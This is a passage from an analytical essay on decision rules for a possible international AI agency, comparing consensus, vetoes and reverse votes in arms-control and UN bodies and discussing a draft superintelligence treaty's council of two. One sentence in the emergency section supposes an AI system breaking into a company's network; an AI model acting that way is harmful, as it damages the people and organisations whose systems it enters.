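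In January 2010 Pakistan blocked adoption of the Conference's agenda, normally a formality, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Here We Go Again* (2010). When Egypt's ambassador proposed a new program in March 2012, Pakistan blocked that too. Since then the Conference has set up groups to discuss its subjects, but it has not started treaty negotiations.

Pakistan wanted to delay a ban on further production of fissile material because India had more of it, and a ban would have made that lead permanent. In 2009 Pakistan's delegate told the Conference that procedure and substance were linked and that national security came first (UN Geneva (2009)). The dispute about chairs let Pakistan delay the ban without voting against a program it had just accepted.

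It is harder to tell how many other states wanted the same result. *CD fails to adopt a programme of work. Again* (Fihn and Irsten, 2012) notes that no other delegation spoke against the 2012 program. Some states may have supported it, but any that privately disliked it could have stayed silent and let Pakistan take the blame.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The disarmament talks most closely related to AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement, but the group's mandate required it to work and adopt its report by consensus, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General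 and ICRC calls* (2023). The group's chair admitted in March 2026 that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on, ThePrint reported.

By then most governments wanted to go further. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. These figures come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which also reports that Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

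The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda and stopped the conference before noon on its first day. Diplomats said Russian objections on procedure also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention.

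Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty. The majority weakened the proposal from a protocol to an instrument with the "presumption of a protocol", and then to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still committed states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to the commitment to negotiate and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

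States agreed to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The expert group may recommend that it become a binding protocol, but any party can block this. The majority made most of the concessions because it needed Russia's consent, while Russia could accept having no agreement. The United States could also leave most of the objecting to Russia. Diplomats said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks but American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian.

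Armies have not had to wait for the talks to end before using autonomous weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If an international AI agency needed consensus to limit training runs, delay would similarly favor the AI powers, which could keep training models while negotiations continued.

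### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. On May 22, 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the document forward. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed final document, after those in 2015 and 2022.

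*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that negotiators at the 11th NPT Review Conference dropped a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear program, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new arms treaty. The conference still deadlocked over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

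The failure did not suspend the treaty or stop inspections, because the IAEA works under its own statute and its Board decides by vote. An AI treaty could protect its inspectors the same way, by keeping their mandate separate from any political conference that requires consensus.

### Ways around a block

Supporters of a blocked text have sometimes taken it to a body that decides by vote. The table shows the two main cases and a third in which members held a vote their treaty already allowed.

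| Decision | Who prevented consensus | Vote | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | India, in the Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly: 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Not in force; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria, at a UN conference | General Assembly: 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | In force since 2014; the United States, Russia and India are not parties |
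| Power to attribute chemical attacks, 2018 | Russia, Syria, Iran and others, in the chemical weapons body | Plenary of that body: 82 to 24 | No member left, but Russia and Syria rejected the findings |

In 1996 Australia submitted the blocked test-ban text to the General Assembly as a resolution. This got around India's objection to adopting the treaty, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The vote was still useful because states set up a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. For more than 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, North Korea was the only state known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion.

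The Arms Trade Treaty moved faster. In 2009 the United States had agreed to negotiations only if they worked by consensus. When three states blocked the text in March 2013, its supporters took it to the General Assembly five days later, and the United States voted for it. The US Senate never approved the treaty, and President Trump announced in 2019 that the country would not join. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, which shows that a state that doesn't support a treaty at first can still accept it later.

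In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted on a British proposal to let its inspectors name who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, the inspectors could establish only that someone had used them. The measure needed two-thirds of members present and voting. It passed with 77% of the yes and no votes, although its supporters made up only about 42% of all 193 members. In 2020, the OPCW's new investigators named the Syrian air force as responsible for three attacks, and in 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

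Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the consensus-based talks, as governments did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Several European states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

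The other option is Article 8 of the CCW, under which the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to negotiate a protocol if a majority of the parties agrees to a written proposal, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A majority is 65 states, and the campaign counts 66 parties that were ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text. Some of these might not support a conference that Russia and the United States opposed. The conference would also have to adopt any protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so one government might still claim a veto.

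### Does the rule cause the deadlock?

Critics blame consensus for these failures. Its defenders reply that the rule reveals disagreement that already exists, and that a vote would only drive the outvoted states to leave the talks. The survey evidence described earlier cannot settle this, but in a few cases states faced much the same question under different rules, so the outcomes can be compared.

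The test-ban treaty is the clearest comparison, because the same text failed under consensus and passed by majority vote within weeks. The treatment of Iran is a looser comparison. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by majority vote in June 2025, but the next year the NPT conference could not agree on a document even after deleting the word "non-compliance". The conference is much larger than the Board, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. In both cases, though, the consensus rule let a few states block a decision that most others wanted.

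Consensus does not always produce deadlock. The Conference on Disarmament already required consensus when it completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, after the end of the Cold War had brought the main powers closer together. A vote would have done little to resolve the dispute over fissile material, since Pakistan could have stayed out of the treaty and continued production. In 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or joined the treaty.

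The effect of a vote depends on whether the majority needs the objectors to carry out the decision. OPCW members could investigate attacks in Syria and publish the results while Russia objected, but the 122 states that voted for the nuclear ban treaty could not dismantle other countries' warheads. The majority on an AI council could publish a finding about an undeclared data center or fund research into new inspection methods, but only the state hosting the data center could reliably halt a training run there.

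States that lose a contested vote do not always leave the organization. Russia and Syria stayed in the OPCW after losing one in 2018, probably because leaving would have deprived them of information and influence and looked like an admission of guilt. States find it easier to decline a new treaty than to leave an organization they have already joined. An agency that expects contested votes should therefore concentrate on getting the AI powers to join on terms they can accept.

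Consensus can also hide disagreement, because a government can claim to support an agreement while relying on another to block it. By contrast, the 163-to-5 vote on autonomous weapons recorded each state's position, including China's abstention.

### Why NATO and the OECD can still act

Forethought lists NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, among the bodies that require unanimity. Both make decisions regularly, partly because their members want similar things and can let a decision pass without taking part in it. In 2011 Germany allowed NATO to take command of the air campaign in Libya but sent no aircraft.

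NATO has also deadlocked. In February 2003 France, Germany and Belgium blocked plans to defend Turkey in case of a war in Iraq. The other allies moved the decision to NATO's defense planning committee, where France had no seat, and Germany and Belgium agreed there six days later. Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's membership until 2024, almost two years after it applied. Most allies had little choice but to bargain, because no committee could admit a new member without Turkey and Hungary.

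Under the OECD's founding convention, a decision does not bind a member that abstains, so the member has less reason to block it. Much of the OECD's work consists of recommendations, such as its 2019 principles on AI. Since 2006, members have decided some matters by a special majority of 60%, unless at least three members that together pay a quarter or more of the main budget object.

These arrangements would suit an AI agency's technical standards, since most members could adopt a test while one or two abstained, but they would not suit a compute limit. If the state with the most compute could exempt itself by abstaining, the limit would not apply where it mattered most, and rivals would hesitate to accept it.

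### Consensus with a time limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers drafters the most useful compromise. Members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they have not reached it when an issue comes up for decision, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again to broker agreement. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares also sets a 24-hour period, in which an AI council can review emergency limits.

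The rule for the final vote largely determines how much each member can demand during negotiations. On the example council, A could block any decision under pure consensus. If a two-thirds vote could follow, A would need four other members to block a decision with it, and eight smaller members could wait for the deadline and then outvote it. Both AI powers would therefore judge a consensus-then-vote rule mainly by its voting stage. For compute limits, that stage could require majorities of both the AI powers and the other members, as the double-majority rules do. Each AI power would keep its veto, but a single small state could no longer block a decision.

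States can continue to decide by consensus even when the rules allow a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has always let OPCW members vote, but they rarely did so until the dispute over Syria. Votes became more common once Russia and Western governments no longer expected to persuade each other.

A time limit on decisions doesn't help if a government can block the agenda, because the issue then never comes up for decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a simple majority of those voting settle questions of procedure. An AI treaty should do the same for agendas, chairs and observers, and let a set number of members place an item before the council. It should also specify how members decide whether a question is procedural, because a state that expected to lose a procedural vote would have reason to call the question substantive.

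In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted a "consensus minus one" rule, which let it act without the consent of a state that had clearly and grossly violated its commitments. Members used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia from their decisions. They did not suspend Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because Belarus could have blocked the decision. That March Russia also ended the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine by refusing to renew its mandate. If an AI agency had to renew its inspectors' mandate by consensus, any one member could end inspections in the same way.

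An agency could relax the consensus rule by excluding only the accused state's vote or by letting any proposal pass despite a single objection. If the example council excluded only the accused state's vote, A could not block a finding against itself, but one ally still could. If the council allowed one objection, A would need one other member to join it to block anything. Allowing one objection would help a small council more than a large one. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, it would raise the chance of success from 54% to 88% with 12 members and from 17% to 47% with 35. With 190 members, only about one proposal in 1,550 would pass even with one objection allowed.

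## Vetoes for the great powers and the role of the UN Security Council

Consensus lets any member of an organization, however small, block a decision. The founders of the United Nations limited that power to five states in the Security Council, and an AI treaty could limit it to two. Drafters also have to decide how far to rely on the Security Council. The IAEA reports states to the Council when they break their nuclear obligations, and an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would probably do the same.

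### The bargain of 1945

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each member of the Security Council one vote. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, need nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by any of the five defeats it. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, under a practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971.

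The great powers expected to provide most of the troops and money for keeping the peace. At the San Francisco conference in June 1945, they argued in a joint statement that they could not take on this duty if other states could commit them against their will. An attempt to coerce one of them might also start another world war. American officials doubted that the Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, would accept a charter without a veto.

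Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter. The conference then approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

The smaller states got something in return. The five permanent members cannot act without votes from elected members. They now need four such votes, so seven elected members can block a decision that all five want. The General Assembly may discuss almost any subject, and no state has a veto there. The Charter also provided for a conference to review its terms, but that conference has never met.

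If all 15 members vote yes or no at random, a substantive proposal passes in 848 of 32,768 possible voting patterns (2.6%). Changing a single permanent member's vote would change the outcome in 5.2% of patterns, compared with 0.5% for an elected member, so the veto gives a permanent member about ten times as much voting power as an elected one.

The same dispute soon arose over atomic energy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and refused to give up its veto, because the United States had far more allies in the UN. In December the UN Atomic Energy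 Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American version, thought the veto clause was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. The clause was probably one of several obstacles, since the Soviet Union also opposed intrusive inspections and was building its own bomb.

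### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for great-power vetoes for AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement regulates training runs by size, measured in FLOP (the number of calculations a run uses).

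| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for activities such as safety tests and medical technology |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Some existing models were trained with more computing power than the limit above which training runs are banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model.

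An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It approves inspections of suspected sites, appoints the director-general and sets policy and the budget, which its members fund. Every new measure needs consensus. A technical body tracks chips and proposes changes to the rules, but either power can veto its decisions, including emergency changes that the director-general wants to extend beyond 30 days.

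Either power can also refuse a monitored training run or require modifications to it. Before such a run can begin in any member state, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve it in writing.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. Under this draft, large training runs remain banned unless both powers agree to allow them, so a veto usually favors restraint. If the United States wanted to raise the limit for its own developers, China could veto the change. But either power could also block a stricter limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years despite the draft's restrictions on research, a run at the permitted limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. The council would then need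 to lower the limit to preserve the limit's original effect.

The main argument for a council of two is that no agreement would work without both powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both powers paused without worldwide enforcement, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by the two to bring in nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. They also want changes to require the approval of only a few states, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The council could admit more members later, a choice they leave to negotiation.

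Speed is a weaker reason for excluding other states than it first appears. If A and B vote at random on a council of two, a proposal passes in one of the four possible voting patterns (25%). On the 12-member example council, if a proposal needs seven votes and A and B each have a veto, it passes in 638 patterns (15.6%), the same result as under some of the weighted rules described earlier. But if each member has a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable proposal, both councils pass it about 90% of the time, because nearly all the risk of deadlock comes from A and B rather than from the need for other members' votes. Meetings of 12 would still take longer to arrange, and secrets would be harder to keep.

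### What outsiders would give up

A government outside the council would accept heavy obligations under this draft with no vote on them. A Japanese company that wanted to train a model in the monitored range, for example, would have to report its training code and data, give the technical body supervised access to them, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but the United States and China could still delay a competitor or learn about its methods. Japanese inspectors would have no equivalent right over American or Chinese training runs.

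States that did not join could not own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and members would restrict exports to them. Any member can raise a concern or ask for an inspection, and the two powers may invite selected states to their discussions, but only the council decides. Many governments would probably object, as Denmark and India did to the first plan for the IAEA's Board, although that plan at least gave other countries some elected seats. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the Board, but no member of the Board has a veto.

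The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to the opposite extreme, with a majority of elected states and no vetoes. This gives outsiders a better reason to join, but the two AI powers would have to accept orders they voted against.

A two-member council would not satisfy every American objection either. Each power could block new limits it opposed, but each would also have the right to stop a training run on the other's soil. The current US government rejects global governance of AI and would be unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors at American data centers, even with a veto.

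### How a veto holder could protect itself

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the council. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data center, and the United States could veto an inspection of an American one. Even after the council approved an inspection, the inspected state could reject individual inspectors. The council also decides whether a state has violated the agreement, and the draft makes no exception for a council member accused of a violation.

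The proposal includes two provisions meant to make up for this. Both powers receive everything the technical body learns and conduct their own intelligence gathering, so a veto could not easily keep a violation secret. Any member may also take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, they come only after milder measures such as sanctions.

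The council reviews each such action afterward. Because it acts by consensus, the state that launched a strike could presumably veto a finding against itself. If a power blocked an inspection that its rival thought urgent, the rival would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and attacking a nuclear-armed country. The rival would be less likely to face that choice if inspectors could enter without a vote, although the host could still refuse them entry.

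### Narrower vetoes

A treaty could limit A and B's veto to amendments, take it away from a state accused of a breach, require both states to object before a decision is blocked, or let the veto lapse after a set time. The table compares rules for ordinary decisions on the example council. Every rule also requires seven of the 12 votes. The last column uses Coleman's measure of the power to block.

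| Rule | Who can block alone | Patterns that pass | A's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes, or vetoes on amendments only | Nobody | 1,586 (38.7%) | 29.1% |
| A and B each have a veto | A or B | 638 (15.6%) | 100% |
| The same, but A is accused and keeps only its ordinary vote | B | 1,024 (25%) | 24.6% |
| A and B have a veto only if both object | Nobody | 1,410 (34.4%) | 45.2% |

A veto on amendments would stop other states from giving the agency new powers. Under the UN Charter, an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it, so any of them can also block an attempt to abolish the veto. An AI power would not accept a veto limited to amendments unless the original treaty gave the agency narrow powers. If the treaty allowed the council to halt training runs by majority vote, seven other members could still halt that state's runs.

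Taking the veto away from an accused state would prevent it from blocking action against itself. Article 27 of the UN Charter does this in a limited way, by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement. The rule does not apply to sanctions or force, and members have seldom followed it. Argentina did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory, but Russia vetoed resolutions on its own actions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. An AI treaty would need a clear trigger, such as a written report from the director-general, because otherwise any member could remove another's veto by accusing it. Each AI power would also worry about losing its veto in a case where its rival kept one.

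Requiring two vetoes to block a decision causes much less deadlock than requiring one, but two allies can still block it together. In March 2024, Russia alone vetoed the renewal of a panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. In September 2026, Russia and China both vetoed the renewal of a similar panel for Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). A two-veto rule would have saved the North Korean panel but not the Iranian one. If only the United States and China held vetoes over AI under this rule, neither could block an order alone, so each would fear an order that its rival supported.

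A lapsing veto could end on a fixed date or only delay each decision. In the first case, A and B might have full vetoes for ten years and then ordinary votes. They could use those years to test the agency, but a power that distrusted it might leave just before the deadline. In the second, a power could delay a decision for, say, 60 days, after which seven votes would pass it. That delay would do little harm if the decision were about technical standards, but a dangerous training run might finish before the 60 days ended.

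Drafters could also make vetoes more embarrassing. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each Security Council veto to debate it. The vetoes of 2024 and 2026 show that the prospect of a debate does not deter a determined government, but it may make vetoes over minor matters less common.

### From the IAEA to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any breach to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides by simple majority. If it finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. No state has a veto at these stages. The Security Council can then impose sanctions, but any permanent member can veto them.

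| State | When the Board reported it | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 and February 2003 | In 1993 it asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT; it imposed sanctions only after a nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Iran | February 2006 | It demanded a halt to uranium enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December |
| Syria | June 2011 | It discussed the case in private and took no action |
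| Iran | September 2026 | It put the subject on its agenda the next day despite Russian and Chinese opposition |

The Security Council handled these nuclear cases under the same voting rule, but the outcomes differed widely. In 1993 China abstained on a mild resolution about North Korea and opposed sanctions. In 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb, all five permanent members supported sanctions. They also agreed that year on the first sanctions against Iran, although Russia and China had weakened the text. In 2011 Russia and China opposed action against Syria over a suspected reactor that Israel had already destroyed. Because of the veto, the Council could not act without the great powers' agreement, and changes in their interests largely determined when they agreed.

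The Board's own decisions also took time. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 9, 2026. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" a breach, but it had put off doing so three times, according to ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). An AI treaty could prevent such delays by requiring the director-general to send the report within a fixed number of days of a finding.

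Few observers expected the new referral to lead to further sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). However, they could not keep Iran off the agenda, because Article 27 gives no veto over procedural decisions. The Council voted 11 to 2 on September 10 to take up the issue, with two abstentions, as Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports. A week later, the proposal to renew the Iran panel received the same vote but failed, because it was a substantive matter that Russia and China could veto.

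### A veto that restored sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual effect of a veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. The other parties wanted to be able to restore them quickly if Iran cheated, but Russia or China might have vetoed a resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure that people call "snapback":

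1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran is failing significantly to keep its promises.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution in the second step, even if the Council did not agree that Iran was at fault. If the example council used this procedure for a temporary pause on training, and A and B had full vetoes, a motion to lift the pause would pass in 15.6% of voting patterns, and the pause would continue in the rest.

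France, Germany and Britain started the 30-day process for restoring sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Two attempts to prolong the sanctions relief failed in September. Each received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against, so the threat of a veto did not decide the outcome. The sanctions returned on September 27, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

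Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. According to the United Nations account, Russia argues that the European states had broken the deal themselves and so lost the right to use the procedure. Both countries also blame the United States, which left the deal in 2018. They say that all the restrictions ended on October 18, 2025, the expiry date of Resolution 2231, and Iran agrees. The Western governments reply that the sanctions had already returned by then and bind every UN member.

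The dispute has left the sanctions formally in force but with little means of monitoring them. The committee responsible for them still had no chair in September 2026 because Council members could not agree on one. China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, according to The National. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that one option was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one the United States and its allies set up after the North Korean panel closed.

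An AI treaty that copied snapback would need to protect the monitoring of restored limits as well as the decision to restore them. It could name the monitoring body, guarantee its budget and let the director-general appoint its staff. It should also specify who may start the process and who settles a dispute about that right. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran deal, and most Council members denied that it still had the right to. A hostile member could also trigger automatic penalties without good evidence. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring a finding from inspectors first.

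### Should an AI agency depend on the Council?

The Security Council has powers that no AI agency is likely to receive. It can impose sanctions that bind all UN members, including those outside the agency, and it can authorize force. These powers would help if a third country built a secret data center and the great powers agreed that it was dangerous, as they did over North Korea in 2006. An AI treaty should therefore let the agency report cases to the Council.

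Making the agency wait for the Council's approval would be a mistake. The United States and China both have a veto there, so either could block an order to stop its own training runs. The other three permanent members could block action too, including Russia, which has little compute at stake. Approval could also come too late. Fifteen months passed between the IAEA Board's first finding against Iran in 2005 and the Council's first sanctions, while a developer could finish a large training run in a few months.

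The permanent members disagree about whether the Council should regulate AI. At its meeting on September 23, 2026, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Kratsios replied for the United States that the Council should share good practice and not regulate AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia's delegate said that each country should decide its own controls and that dialogue should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua.

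The agency could vote on its own to publish findings, suspend a member's voting rights and stop the member from using any computing center the agency owned. The IAEA has comparable powers to cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend persistent violators. These powers have achieved little against determined governments. When the Board suspended most assistance to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency within days. In 2007 the Board cut back or froze 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

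An AI agency might have more leverage because so few countries make advanced chips. If the treaty required members to stop selling chips and renting cloud capacity to a violator, a council vote could seriously slow most countries' AI programs. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips and already faces American export controls. The threat would be least credible against the United States, because the chip-producing states rely on American military support.

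The most credible penalty for an AI power would probably come from its rival. A treaty between two rival powers, A and B, could provide that if inspectors found A in breach of a compute limit and A did not correct the breach within 30 days, B would no longer have to observe that limit. This would require no vote in the Security Council, and A would lose the benefit of B's restraint. But it would also allow B to carry out a dangerous training run of its own, so it would deter A only if A believed that B would exceed the limit.

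The use of force would be the hardest measure for an agency to authorize alone. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and obligations under the Charter override those in other treaties. Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on a right of self-defense that includes striking before an attack. Many governments reject a right that broad, and a country that never joined the agreement would not have consented to such strikes.

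## Deciding in an emergency

An AI system can break into a company's network, or a developer can finish a dangerous training run, before a council has had time to meet. Emergency rules let someone act first and leave the vote until later. To write them, drafters have to decide:

1. who may declare an emergency;
2. how much evidence that person or state needs;
3. which measures take effect at once;
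4. who can stop those measures, and with what majority;
5. when the measures lapse if nobody renews them.

### Votes that stop a measure

In most votes, a measure fails if too few members support it. Under a reverse vote, the measure takes effect unless a stated majority votes to stop it. The snapback of sanctions on Iran used the same idea.

Suppose the director-general orders an inspection and puts it to the example council, where four members support it, three oppose it and five abstain. If the treaty requires a majority of all members to vote in favor, the inspection fails because it has only four of the seven votes it needs. If the treaty lets the inspection proceed unless a majority of all members votes against it, it goes ahead because its opponents have only three of the seven votes they need. Abstentions are likely in an emergency because some governments won't have studied the evidence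 yet and others won't want to offend an AI power.

If every member votes, a reverse vote amounts to an ordinary vote with a lower threshold.

| Rule on the example council | Supporters needed if all 12 vote | Patterns in which the measure goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members must vote in favor | 7 | 1,586 (38.7%) |
| Goes ahead unless seven vote against | 6 | 2,510 (61.3%) |
| Goes ahead unless nine vote against | 4 | 3,797 (92.7%) |
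| Goes ahead unless all 12 vote against | 1 | 4,095 (99.98%) |

An AI power would lose much of its ability to block decisions under such a rule. By Coleman's measure, A's power to block is 4.3% when opponents need nine votes, compared with 29.1% when a proposal needs seven votes in favor. A is therefore more likely to accept a reverse vote for a short pause or an inspection than for a permanent order.

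WTO members use the most extreme version of reverse voting. They adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless every member present, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. Before 1995 the losing government could block a ruling. Since then members have adopted hundreds of rulings and have never rejected one. But appointing appeal judges still requires ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a losing government can now prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing it. An AI agency with reverse votes on inspections could fail similarly if members had to appoint its chief inspector by consensus.

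### Existing procedures and their clocks

The table compares the WTO's rule with four procedures for more urgent matters.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What members can do | Time limit for that step | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | Stop it with three-quarters of the council (31 of 41) | 12 hours | None requested by July 2025 |
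| On-site inspection, nuclear test-ban treaty | Any member state | Approve it with 30 of 51 council votes | 96 hours | Treaty not in force |
| Oil sharing, International Energy Agency | The secretariat | Stop it with 60% of the combined votes and about three-quarters of members | 8 days | Never in the agency's first 50 years |
| Health emergency, World Health Organization (WHO) | The director-general | Advise, but not vote | 48 hours to consult the affected state | Repeatedly since 2009 |
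| Trade ruling, WTO | A panel that has decided a case | Reject it by consensus | 60 days | Hundreds of rulings |

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The director-general checks that the request is complete and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and its debate may not delay the inspectors. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of them vote to stop it.

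The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) makes an inspection harder to start. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has collected lawfully, for example by satellite. The director-general passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. If 22 of the council's 51 members abstain or vote no, the inspection can't begin.

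Once an inspection has begun under the test-ban treaty, council members vote on whether to stop it, not on whether to continue it. Inspectors report their progress within 25 days and carry on unless 26 council members vote within 72 hours to stop them. An AI treaty could use the same combination, so that an intrusive inspection would need members' approval to start but a small shift in political opinion could not end it halfway.

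The 30-vote requirement was a concession to China, which had wanted two-thirds and would not accept the simple majority in an earlier draft. China would therefore probably resist a reverse vote on letting inspectors into its data centers, although it accepted one for chemical weapons inspections.

### Why states have not requested inspections

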